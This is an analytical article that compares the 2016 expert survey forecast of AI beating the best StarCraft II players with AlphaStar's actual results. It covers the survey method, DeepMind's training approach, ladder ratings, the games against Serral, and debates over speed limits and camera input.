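# The 2016 expert forecast of AI beating the best StarCraft II players, and how AlphaStar measured up to it

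## The survey question and the date it gave

In May and June 2016, a team led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. One task was beating the best human players of StarCraft II, a strategy video game, at least half the time. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening within six years, by about mid-2022. Kahn (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2* that DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a program called AlphaStar that could compete with the world's top players. People still disagree about whether AlphaStar fulfilled the forecast.

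Much of the disagreement is about wording. The survey question specified an opponent, a success rate and a kind of input, and the instructions above it gave the word "feasible" a special meaning. A program can meet some of these conditions and miss others. The date also needs careful interpretation, because no respondent gave it. It was calculated from answers that varied widely.

### The game

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game made by Blizzard Entertainment. In standard competitive play, two players each pick one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have completely different units. Each player gathers resources, spends them on buildings and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's. The game ends when one player loses all their buildings or leaves.

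StarCraft II players act simultaneously. According to *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), the game engine runs 22 steps per second and games tend to last more than ten minutes, so even a ten-minute game has about 13,000 moments at which a player could act. Each moment offers a very large choice of commands, since players direct their units by selecting points on the screen. A "fog of war" hides enemy units unless a friendly unit is close enough to see them, so players cannot see most of what the opponent is doing. This makes scouting valuable and bluffing possible. Mistakes can also take a long time to show. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a poor choice of units early on may have no effect until the armies meet. A program that learns from wins and losses then has to work out which of thousands of earlier decisions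 caused the loss.

Players find ranked opponents through an online ladder, which gives each player a matchmaking rating (MMR) and uses it to rank players and pair those of similar strength. Two players with the same rating should each win about half their games against each other, so MMR is a natural way to measure a milestone that requires a 50% success rate. Grandmaster is the top league in each region, but its members are not necessarily among the best players in the world, and many would lose most of their games against a champion.

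The speed at which a player issues commands is usually measured in actions per minute (APM). Raw APM includes repeated and empty commands, which effective APM leaves out. Speed matters because a person has to use a mouse and keyboard, while a program need not. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, how well AlphaStar compares with people depends on whether it may give commands faster than a human can.

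### Whom the researchers asked, and what

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) completed the survey. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. Every tenth respondent received $250.

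With a response rate of 21%, the sample could be skewed. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and found that respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,740 versus 4,530) and fewer years in the field (8.6 versus 11.1), though they judged the differences small. They also found that neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the same was true of the StarCraft answers.

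The small sample is a bigger worry. Each respondent saw a random four of the 32 milestones, and only 24 people gave forecasts for StarCraft, the fewest for any milestone, compared with 52 for the most answered. They were experts in machine learning generally and did not have to know the game to be selected.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording. The task was to "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", and to do it "given a video of the screen". A short description of the game followed, covering its continuous time, huge action space, partly hidden enemies, and long-term strategy, such as preparing a surprise attack and hiding it.

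The input clause most naturally means that the program receives the video a human player sees and must work out which shapes are units and who owns them. Respondents had no working example to refer to. Blizzard and DeepMind announced their joint StarCraft II project only in November 2016, according to the timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. In *StarCraft II* (2017), researchers from the two companies introduced a learning environment for the game but still planned access to the screen's actual pixels for a future release.

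The item sets no limit on actions per minute (APM) or on practice, although the survey's Go milestone let the program train on only as many games as the best human players have played. Grace and colleagues also did not specify how many of "the best" players a program must face, over how many games, or whether it must master all three races. A strict reader and a generous one can therefore reach different verdicts on the same match results without either misreading the item.

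The survey asked when the task would become feasible, meaning that "one of the best resourced labs" could get it working in under a year if it chose to. Respondents were instructed to ignore whether any lab would choose to. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire, has the same definition in both versions of the question.

This makes the forecast easier to confirm than to refute. If a program meets the milestone on a given day, the task was feasible by then, and perhaps as much as a year earlier. If no program has met it by mid-2022, the task may still have been feasible, because capable labs could have worked on other things. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, changed the definition for this reason in a similar survey run in 2019, asking when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", which an outsider can check.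 They did not repeat the StarCraft milestone, however, so the older, looser definition applies here.

### Two ways of asking

Grace and colleagues put the timing question in two forms and gave each respondent only one. In the fixed-probabilities framing, people said in how many years the task would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. For StarCraft the median answers were 2, 5 and 10 years. In the fixed-years framing, people said how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, and AI Impacts lists medians of 70%, 90% and 99%. (The text of the 2017 paper gives the middle interval as 25 years, but the questionnaire has 20.)

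Both groups in effect gave a probability for mid-2026, ten years after the survey. The first group's median answer reached 90% by then, while the second group's was 70%. A consistent forecaster would give compatible answers under both framings, because they sample different points on what should be the same probability curve. With so few people in each group, some of the gap could be chance. But Grace and colleagues saw framing effects in all their prediction questions, and AI Impacts notes that people consistently gave later forecasts when asked for the chance within a set number of years. Grace and colleagues averaged over the two framings because the forecasting literature offered no clear guidance on which is more accurate.

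The medians hide how far apart the respondents were. Zhang and colleagues went back to the 2016 data and published the spread of answers, with twelve people in each framing:

| What respondents estimated | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8.5 | 60 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 5 | 8.2 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
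| Chance within 10 years | 5% | 20% | 55% | 83% | 100% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 38% | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| Chance within 50 years | 40% | 58% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

One expert thought the task as likely as not within two years, and another put the same point at sixty.

The table's fixed-probabilities medians match those from AI Impacts, but its fixed-years medians are 55%, 85% and 97% where AI Impacts has 70%, 90% and 99%. Neither team explains the difference. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is a single extra respondent, who could easily shift the median in a group this small. The median of twelve answers lies halfway between the sixth and the seventh, so neighbouring answers of 40% and 70% would give 55%, and one more optimistic answer would move the median to 70%. The same arithmetic works for the other two intervals, with neighbouring answers of 80% and 90%, then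 95% and 99%.

### From the answers to mid-2022

Six years does not appear among any of these medians. Grace and colleagues reached it in three steps.

They first turned each person's three answers into a continuous curve, which gives the probability that the task will be feasible by any given date. For this they used the gamma distribution, a family of curves defined by two numbers. The "shape" determines whether the chance of success is concentrated near the start or builds up later, and the "scale" stretches the curve over a shorter or longer period. A computer searched for the pair of numbers that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. In an example not taken from the paper, if someone gave exactly the median answers of 2, 5 and 10 years, a gamma curve with shape 3 and scale 1.87 would fit almost perfectly, reaching 10% at 2.1 years, 50% at 5.0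 and 90% just short of 10.

Next they averaged the probabilities from every respondent's curve for each future year, which produced one combined curve for the group. They then found where this curve crosses 50%. For StarCraft that was six years after the survey, or about mid-2022. Of the 32 milestones, only winning at the game Angry Birds, winning the World Series of Poker and folding laundry had earlier dates.

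Grace and colleagues call the six years a "median". AI Impacts explains that this is the point where the averaged curve reaches 50%, not the date that splits the respondents in half. The distinction matters when opinions are this spread out. Among the twelve people who named a date for an even chance, the median was 5 years but the mean was 10.8, because a few very late answers pulled it up. Averaging probabilities reduces the effect of such answers, since one person among 24 can lower the combined curve by at most about four percentage points in any year, however late their date.

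A simpler calculation shows how the two framings fit together. It is an illustration and not the authors' procedure. Suppose that in each year in which the task is not yet feasible, it has the same chance of becoming so. The probability of success within t years is then

P(t) = 1 − e^(−ht)

where h is the constant yearly hazard. (This is the gamma curve with shape 1.) Setting P(10) to 70%, the ten-year median from AI Impacts, gives h = −ln(0.3)/10, or about 0.12. The formula then gives 91% at 20 years, against the respondents' 90%. It reaches 50% at ln(2)/0.12, or about 5.8 years, close to the 5 years that the other group gave directly. On these figures the two groups roughly agreed on when the odds would be even, and differed mainly in how confident they were about the years after that.

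That agreement depends on using the 70% median. With the 55% median in Zhang and colleagues' table, the hazard falls to about 0.08 and the halfway point moves to 8.7 years, or early 2025. Grace and colleagues got the published date by fitting curves to the individual answers, not from either median. Still, twelve of the 24 people whose answers produced the mid-2022 date may have had a later one in mind, which is a reason not to treat it as a sharp line.

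### Other ways to combine the same answers

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement. Zhang and colleagues tested the choice of how to combine them by applying two methods to the 2016 answers. The original method averaged everyone's probabilities year by year. The other drew a single curve from the median of all the shape numbers and the median of all the scale numbers.

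| Method | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 2018.7 | 2022.5 | 2033.3 |
| Median curve parameters | 2020.5 | 2023.3 | 2027.2 |

The even-chance dates are less than a year apart, so mid-2022 holds up reasonably well, but the rest of the curve does not. Averaging spreads the middle half of the forecast over more than fourteen years, while the median parameters give less than seven. The difference probably comes from the sceptics. In the fixed-years group, a quarter of respondents gave the task no more than a 58% chance even within fifty years, and their curves keep the average low for decades but affect a median much less.

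Zhang and colleagues preferred the median parameters, citing evidence that the method produces more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. They cautioned that every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so the method can't represent the view that a task may never become feasible, which probably makes the combined curve too steep. A StarCraft program that met every condition in January 2019 would have been no great surprise on the averaged curve, arriving just after the 25% point, but it would have come a year and a half before the 25% point on the median-parameter curve.

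## What AlphaStar was and whom it beat

DeepMind first showed AlphaStar to the public on 24 January 2019, about two and a half years after the survey. AlphaStar was more than one program. The January version played one race on one map. The version that reached Grandmaster later that year played all three races under tighter restrictions, and in November visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention, could also play against AlphaStar. The opponents and conditions differed each time, so each set of results bears differently on the survey question.

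### Imitation first, then a league

AlphaStar's core is a neural network that takes a list of visible units and their properties and outputs a command. The command specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible choices at each step at about 10^26.

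Trial and error is unlikely to work in a space that large. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units and then builds some aircraft by chance. It will use them badly and lose more often, because aircraft help only after a long series of correct moves. If the program keeps whatever raises its win rate, it would stop building aircraft before learning to use them well.

DeepMind therefore started by training AlphaStar to imitate people. For the later version, the team trained the network to predict what a player would do next, using 971,000 replays of games by players rated above 3,500 MMR (roughly the top 22%). They then trained it further on 16,000 replays of wins by players rated above 6,200.

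Imitation alone made AlphaStar a decent amateur. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's announcement of the January version, the program at this stage won 95% of its games against StarCraft II's built-in "Elite" AI. The Elite AI is a weak opponent. DeepMind placed it at around gold level, the third-lowest of the ladder's seven leagues. The later version, when trained only by imitation, played people on the ladder, where it averaged 3,699 MMR and ranked above 84% of human players.

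The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the network played games and training made the choices that led to wins more likely. The main reward, given only at the end of a game, was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training also penalized the network for departing from the choices of the earlier network that imitated human players, and in some games gave it extra reward for following a build order from a human replay.

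Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the human data mattered in a simplified setup with one map and one match-up. They rated the results in Elo points, the system used in chess, with a bot that never acts set at zero. A program trained without human data reached 149 points, well below the game's "very easy" bot at 418. A program trained only to imitate human players reached 936, and one trained with reinforcement learning and every use of human data reached 1,540. AlphaStar therefore did not learn StarCraft from scratch, but the survey item did not require it to.

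Training AlphaStar only against itself would have caused another problem. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that learns to beat its latest version may forget how to beat an older one. DeepMind therefore used a league of competing agents (separately trained copies of the program). At intervals, it saved a frozen copy of each agent and kept it in the league as an opponent.

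The later version's league had a main agent for each race, meant to beat everyone, and nine "exploiters". Three exploiters played only the current main agents to find their flaws, while the other six looked for weaknesses in the whole league. An exploiter did not have to be a good all-round player. If it found an early attack that worked, the main agent kept losing to that attack until it learned a defence. DeepMind periodically reset exploiters to the imitation network so that they would search for something new. In its October 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), the company compared exploiters to friends who help a player train by exposing the player's mistakes.

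The main agents met difficult opponents more often than easy ones. For about half of a main agent's training games, the probability that agent A would face frozen opponent B was

P(B) = (1 − x_B)^p / Σ_C (1 − x_C)^p

where x_B is A's chance of beating B, the sum runs over all candidate opponents C, and p controls how strongly the choice favours hard ones. Take p = 2 as an illustration. An opponent that A beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one that A beats nine times in ten gets 0.01, so A meets the harder opponent 25 times as often. An opponent that A always beats drops out. Another 35% of the games were ordinary self-play, and the rest included games against past opponents that the agent had forgotten how to beat.

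In the simplified setup, adding exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824, a gap that corresponds to winning about five games in six under the Elo formula. The full training run lasted 44 days and left almost 900 frozen players in the league. The January version came from an earlier form of the league that ran for 14 days, during which each agent played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft.

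### Ten games in December 2018

AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December and, after another week of training, beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 on 19 December, according to the timeline by AI Impacts. DeepMind revealed these matches in January, and that month MaNa won a live game against a version that had to use the in-game camera. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) therefore gave the professionals' record as one win in eleven games.

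All ten December games were Protoss against Protoss on the map CatalystLE, the only matchup and map the agents had trained for. Playing Protoss put TLO at a disadvantage, since he normally played Zerg. Synced (2019) reported that he told a commentator he had made many mistakes because he was not a Protoss player. He had practised with about a hundred games and rated his Protoss as "not pro level", though probably still in the top percentile of players. His loss shows that AlphaStar could beat a very good player, but TLO playing Protoss was not one of the best in the world.

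MaNa was a tougher test because he specialized in Protoss and played it against AlphaStar. DeepMind described him as one of the world's strongest players and among the ten strongest with Protoss. According to Korzekwa (2020), he apparently finished 13th in the 2018 StarCraft II World Championship Series Circuit, which had separate standings from the Korean leagues. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar was at "a broadly high professional level", but did not conclude that it was stronger than MaNa in general.

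AlphaStar beat MaNa 5–0. Five games is a small sample, but if the two had been evenly matched, AlphaStar would have had only a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of winning all five. It probably had a better than even chance of winning a game against him under those conditions.

MaNa faced a different agent in each of the five games. DeepMind drew the agents from a Nash distribution, the mixture of league members that was hardest for any other member to exploit, and used each one only once. A human professional in a five-game match can usually use the first game to learn what the opponent likes to do, but each new agent had its own habits, so MaNa had much less to learn from. The survey item doesn't rule out changing agents between games, but the score is weak evidence of how he would have done against one fixed program that he could study.

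### Anonymous games on the ladder

The later version addressed several of these objections. It had one network for each race, played on the same maps as everyone else, used a camera interface, and had stricter limits on its actions. In July 2019, players on the European server received a notice that they could opt in to possible matches against AlphaStar. It then played under anonymous accounts against opponents chosen by the game's usual matchmaking system.

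After 27 days of league training AlphaStar was in the top 0.5% of players. The final version, after 44 days, played 30 games with each race. Vinyals and colleagues published the results in *Nature* on 30 October 2019:

| AlphaStar's race | MMR | Ranked above | All games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
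| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, and together they placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players. Protoss looks like its best race. The individual match-ups include too few games to support strong conclusions. As Zerg, for example, AlphaStar rated 6,500 against other Zerg players over six games and 5,531 against Terran over ten.

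AlphaStar won 61 of the 90 games, or 68%. That is above the survey's 50%, but most of the games were against players rated close to AlphaStar, not champions. One viewer who went through the replays put its win rate against Grandmasters at about 55%.

The anonymity also helped AlphaStar, because people who don't know whom they are playing can't prepare for that opponent. But the anonymity wasn't perfect. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, first published by *Nature*, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind then began switching accounts regularly. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. This is a large gap in the evidence, because professionals study their rivals.

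### What a percentile leaves out

AlphaStar was better than 99.8% of players, but that still left many above it. About 90,000 people played on the European server, so the percentiles in the table put roughly 60 of them above AlphaStar's Protoss, 125 above its Terran and 215 above its Zerg. These counts exclude players on the separate ladder in Korea, which had produced every world champion until 2018.

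Percentiles also compress differences at the top. In the figures from Vinyals and colleagues, a rating of 3,500 puts a player in about the top 22% and 3,699 in the top 16%, so about 200 points span 6% of all players. The 440 points between AlphaStar's Zerg and Protoss ratings span less than 0.2%. Two players can therefore both be in the top 0.1% and still be badly mismatched.

MMR is more useful here than the percentile. Players discussing the paper when it came out put the top professionals above 7,000. That is at least 725 points more than AlphaStar's best race. Vinyals and colleagues describe MMR as similar to Elo, and under the chess formula a player who is 725 points behind is expected to win

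1 / (1 + 10^(725/400)) ≈ 1.5%

of games. Blizzard's points may not be worth exactly as much as chess points. But even if each were worth only half as much, the figure would rise only to about 11%. On the ladder evidence alone, AlphaStar fell well short of winning half its games against the best.

Others read the results similarly. David Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest system so far for any StarCraft game but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". He thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. In a comment for DeepMind's October announcement, MaNa praised the games but said that as a professional he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

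In February 2019, the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan gave AlphaStar about a 55% chance of beating any professional within a year, in any match-up, over five games, even with limits on its speed. By July, when the ladder test began, Irpan expected it to beat everyone. In *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, Irpan (2019) called the July prediction "rather decidedly wrong" and lowered the February estimate to 45%. Irpan's mistake, in hindsight, was to assume that DeepMind would announce a public test only if it was already sure of the result.

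### The games against Serral

BlizzCon opened in Anaheim, California, two days after the *Nature* paper appeared. Blizzard had set up computers in an arcade area where anyone could try to beat AlphaStar (Mamiit, 2019, *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*). Blizzard's president, J. Allen Brack, told the audience at the opening ceremony not to expect much, saying, "Three of you will win. I won't win" (mxdwn, 2019).

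One of the people who played AlphaStar was Joona "Serral" Sotala of Finland, the 2018 world champion and the first from outside Korea. He lost his title that same weekend. Upcomer's *Dark wins the StarCraft II WCS Global Finals at BlizzCon 2019* (2019) records that he lost in the semifinals to Reynor, whom the Korean player Dark then beat in the final. Still, Serral was clearly one of the players the survey item was meant to cover, and no one of his standing had a publicly known record against AlphaStar before.

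AlphaStar won four of the five games, according to a commentator who described them one by one online soon afterwards. Serral played Zerg, and the results by AlphaStar's race were as follows:

| AlphaStar's race | Games | AlphaStar's wins | Serral's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Zerg | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Terran | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These games are sparsely documented for such an important result. The *Nature* paper and DeepMind's October announcement came out too early to include them, and neither Mamiit nor mxdwn mentions them, so the score should count as probable rather than official.

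The same commentator thought two of the four wins were very narrow. In the Protoss games, AlphaStar had an excellent economy and controlled its units superbly, but it left gaps between its buildings that Serral's units could use to reach its workers. As Zerg, it won with an early attack that Serral might have held off by playing more safely. As Terran, it lost after it kept building units suited to stopping an early attack, even when Serral had moved on to stronger units.

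The case for AlphaStar is that it won most of its games against a recent world champion, even though by then its speed and view were limited. It also won with two races, while the January version could play only one.

But the conditions favoured AlphaStar. Serral reportedly played without warming up and without his own equipment, which matters in a game that depends heavily on fast, practised hand movements. Three of the five games were against AlphaStar's strongest race, and he had little chance to learn how AlphaStar played. A streamer who also had no warm-up or equipment of his own reportedly beat AlphaStar 7–3 at the same event and seemed to have worked out its habits by the end.

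AlphaStar's results against Serral and the streamer point in opposite directions, and they are almost equally weak evidence. If AlphaStar and Serral had been exactly even, AlphaStar would still have won at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. If it had been exactly even with the streamer, it would have lost at least seven out of ten about 17% of the time.

The Serral result is also hard to reconcile with the ladder ratings. Even at the more generous estimate of an 11% chance per game, AlphaStar would win at least four games out of five only about once in 1,500 attempts, so something must have been different at BlizzCon. The commentator believed DeepMind had brought a newer and more polished version, which would explain part of the gap. Serral's unfamiliar equipment and lack of preparation could explain some of the rest, and the ladder ratings, based on only 30 games per race,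 could have been somewhat low.

A longer match under tournament conditions would have distinguished between these explanations, but DeepMind never held one against a top-ranked champion. When the *Nature* paper came out, the company said it had completed the StarCraft II challenge. Scientific American noted, however, that AlphaStar had not beaten the world's best player, as AI programs had in chess and Go. David Silver, who co-led the project, said the lab might rest at that point.

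The survey item doesn't specify how much practice the human opponent should get, and the importance of the missing match depends partly on this. By November 2019, AlphaStar may well have been good enough to win half its games in a single short series against an unprepared champion. Its chances look worse if the champion could study one fixed version of it over a long series.

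## Speed limits and what AlphaStar could see

After the January broadcast, many players argued more about how AlphaStar played than about whom it had beaten. People play StarCraft II with a mouse and keyboard, on a screen that shows a small part of the map at a time. AlphaStar sent its commands straight to the game and, in its ten wins, had the whole map in view. Critics said this made it faster and more precise than any human could be, and spared it from having to move its view around the map. The survey item behind the forecast sets no limit on speed, but it does require the program to play from a video of the screen.

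### Averages and bursts

DeepMind measured an average of 277 actions per minute for AlphaStar in the December matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. AlphaStar took an average of 350 milliseconds to react. About 250 of those passed before it next looked at the game, and the rest went to choosing a command and passing data back and forth. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or its view of the map.

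The averages only weakly support that conclusion, because human players issue many commands that do nothing. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note saying that TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire keys, which repeat a command very quickly. DeepMind also said that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM were sometimes higher than either player's.

It also matters when a player gives the most commands. Rick Korzekwa examined the second game against MaNa for AI Impacts and found that, over five seconds, MaNa peaked at 615 APM and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa reached his peak early, when little was happening, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building. Korzekwa guessed that he might have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, where most of its commands needed precise timing.

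DeepMind limited AlphaStar's speed, but the limits still allowed such bursts. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, told players that AlphaStar could average at most 600 APM over 5 seconds, 400 over 15, 320 over 30 and 300 over a minute. An average of 600 APM over 5 seconds allows 50 actions, and Slashdot's *Can DeepMind's AI Really Beat Human Starcraft II Champions?* quotes Ars Technica's observation that AlphaStar could apparently take all 50 in a single second. It could hold back actions in quiet periods and use them in a fight.

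The most discussed fight came in one of the games against MaNa. AlphaStar had an army of Stalkers, which can "blink", or teleport a short distance. MaNa had many Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. AlphaStar won anyway by controlling Stalkers in three places at once, as a player complained in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a StarCraft forum discussion. Another viewer thought MaNa could have given the blink commands just as quickly, but could never have picked the right Stalkers out of a crowd so precisely.

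A made-up example shows how much this kind of control can matter. Suppose two armies each have ten identical units. Every unit has 10 points of health and deals 1 point of damage per second, and each army concentrates its fire on one enemy at a time. With equal control, both armies shrink at the same pace until they wipe each other out. Now suppose one side can pull back each damaged unit before it dies, without losing any shooting time. Its ten units keep firing and destroy the enemy in ten seconds. In that time, the shrinking enemy army deals only 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 points of damage, which the first side can spread over its ten units without losing any.

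### How fast is too fast?

Aleksi Pietikäinen wrote an influential essay arguing that AlphaStar won through superhuman execution and that DeepMind probably knew its speed limits had failed. *Did AlphaStar just click faster?*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, reports that AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time and 1,500 for fractions of a second, while the fastest human could not sustain more than 500 for longer than a second or two.

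Vinyals explained that the game's own counter gives some actions extra weight, so a reading of 1,000 APM over five seconds does not necessarily breach DeepMind's limit of 600. The human maximum of 500 APM makes sense only if it counts just useful commands. AI Impacts describes the champion Serral keeping up 600 APM for ten seconds, with about a third of his 100 actions coming from holding down a key.

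Pietikäinen also theorized, as Boing Boing reported, that DeepMind allowed such bursts because AlphaStar had learned needless "spam clicking" from human replays. The spam would have used up its allowance under a tight limit, so, he argued, DeepMind had to loosen the limit, and AlphaStar then learned strategies that depended on superhuman bursts. Vinyals confirmed that the agents did spam commands, especially when moving units. But a reader on LessWrong pointed out that spam clicks don't win battles. If AlphaStar was still spamming, its high APM exaggerated its advantage. The theory works only if AlphaStar later used the extra allowance for useful commands. That is possible, but the essay's peak figures alone aren't enough to show it.

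Korzekwa tried to measure the advantage in battle directly. He asked StarCraft players online which professionals were exceptionally fast, and found 15 usable tournament replays with at least one of them. From each replay, and from the five games between AlphaStar and MaNa, he took about ten five-second peaks. About half were the highest peaks in the whole game, and the rest came only from combat.

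The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but usually peaked at 200 to 350 while fighting. Some combat peaks were higher, but they seemed to include spam or commands for building units. Korzekwa could not confidently say that any human had exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat without spam or building commands. One winner's highest combat peak was 215. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 APM or more in every game it won against MaNa. It averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat 14 times, and over 500 for more than five seconds six times, with no spam that Korzekwa could see.

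Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have "substantially influenced the match", and that AlphaStar probably won through speed. Korzekwa's measurements are better evidence than the averages because they compare the same kind of activity and use unusually fast humans as the standard. However, Korzekwa had to judge by eye which moments counted as combat, and the sample was small. Finding out how AlphaStar would have done at human speed would have taken a rematch with only the speed limit changed.

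The game developer and critic Shamus Young made a similar complaint about what the wins proved in The Escapist's *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II*. He described AlphaStar attacking uphill through a narrow passage with a smaller, weaker army and winning by controlling its units perfectly. He thought this turned a strategy game into a reflex game. But he saw no obvious place to set a speed limit, because a low one would cripple the program to make people feel better and a high one would let it win without good strategy.

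### Speed as part of the skill

A former Grandmaster who had made money coaching StarCraft thought the argument about APM was misguided. MaNa's idle switching between groups shows that human hands can move very fast. The player said people slow down in battle because they need time to work out what to do, and professionals beat amateurs largely because they work it out sooner. If so, AlphaStar's fast, correct commands were evidence of skill, as a strong blitz chess player's quick moves are.

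Korzekwa's measurements fit this account, since the same professionals were about twice as fast outside combat as in it. But they also fit a simpler explanation, that combat requires more accurate mouse movements. Switching between groups takes only a few familiar keys, while saving one Stalker in a crowd takes careful aim, and a player who knows exactly what to do can still miss. AlphaStar never had to aim a mouse, so its commands combined quick decisions with an input method that no human has.

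Players also argued about this in the forum discussion *StarCraft II DeepMind demonstration* (2019). One found it odd that fans admire a Korean professional's superb control of individual units but dismiss it in an AI. Another answered that a unit's value depends on what a player can do with it, so units that are evenly matched when humans control them may not be when a program does. This player concluded that the program is playing almost a different game.

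Speed alone can't explain the wins, though. DeepMind noted that most earlier StarCraft bots kept up thousands or even tens of thousands of actions per minute, and none came close to professional level. A contributor to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* also said AlphaStar was very good at judging which army would win a battle before it began. AlphaStar had evidently learned a good deal about the game, and its control of units made that knowledge more effective. How much of its margin over MaNa it would have kept at human speed is unknown.

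### The screen, the camera and the whole map

What AlphaStar could see matters more to the forecast than its speed limits do. The input it had in its ten December wins was very different from the input the survey item describes. The camera interface, which DeepMind introduced in January and revised for the ladder, falls between the two.

| | Video of the screen | Camera interface | Whole-map raw interface |
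|---|---|---|---|
| What the program receives | Images | Lists of units and their properties, with a simplified map | Lists of units and their properties, with a simplified map |
| Where it sees enemy units in detail | On the current screen | Mainly inside the camera's view | Anywhere outside the fog of war |
| How it identifies a unit | By recognizing it in the image | The game supplies the answer | The game supplies the answer |
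| What it must do to inspect another area | Move the camera | Move the camera | Nothing |

In the December games, AlphaStar could read the properties of every visible unit without moving a camera, though it could not see through the fog of war. Young compared this in The Escapist to playing on a giant monitor that shows the whole battlefield in detail. A person sees distant units only as dots on a small overview map and has to move the camera to identify them, which takes time and actions and takes their view away from somewhere else.

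DeepMind replied that AlphaStar seemed to focus its attention anyway, shifting from one area to another about 30 times a minute, much as MaNa and TLO did. But AlphaStar still had an advantage, because it could shift its attention without using an action or losing sight of the rest of the map. Vinyals said DeepMind had let AlphaStar play without moving a camera mainly to save computing power. A game took AlphaStar about 1,000 moves without camera moves, and adding them could double or triple that number.

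### The live game against MaNa

DeepMind spent seven days training a new agent with the camera interface for the January broadcast. The agent could see details and place commands only within the area its camera showed, and it had to choose when to move the camera. DeepMind reported that it exceeded 7,000 MMR on an internal leaderboard, almost as high as an agent with the whole-map view. This time MaNa won. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II* puts the audience in the tens of thousands.

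The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision* describes how AlphaStar gained the upper hand through its control of units, built a massive army and set off for MaNa's base. MaNa then flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base and did a little damage. AlphaStar could have ignored them or left a few defenders at home, but it turned its whole army around. When the army arrived, MaNa flew his units away, and when it left again, he brought them back. AlphaStar kept turning back until MaNa had an army large enough to beat it.

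One player pointed out online that a single Phoenix, a flying unit that can shoot other aircraft, would have stopped MaNa's transport. AlphaStar chased the transport with three Oracles, which can't attack flying units.

AI Impacts gives at least three possible explanations for the loss. The agent may have struggled with the camera, it may have needed more training, or AlphaStar may have had weaknesses all along and MaNa had now found one. Korzekwa favoured the first two. The agent seemed worse than the earlier ones at handling events on opposite sides of the map. It had also trained for only about half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. The agents that played TLO had similarly short training, and they had lost 94% of their training games against the ones that beat MaNa.

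Young doubted that the camera was to blame, and the repeated mistake does seem to involve more than what AlphaStar could see. AlphaStar noticed the intruders and brought its units home each time, but it didn't find a better response. The internal rating might not have revealed this weakness, because it was based on games between AlphaStar agents, which may never have tried MaNa's trick.

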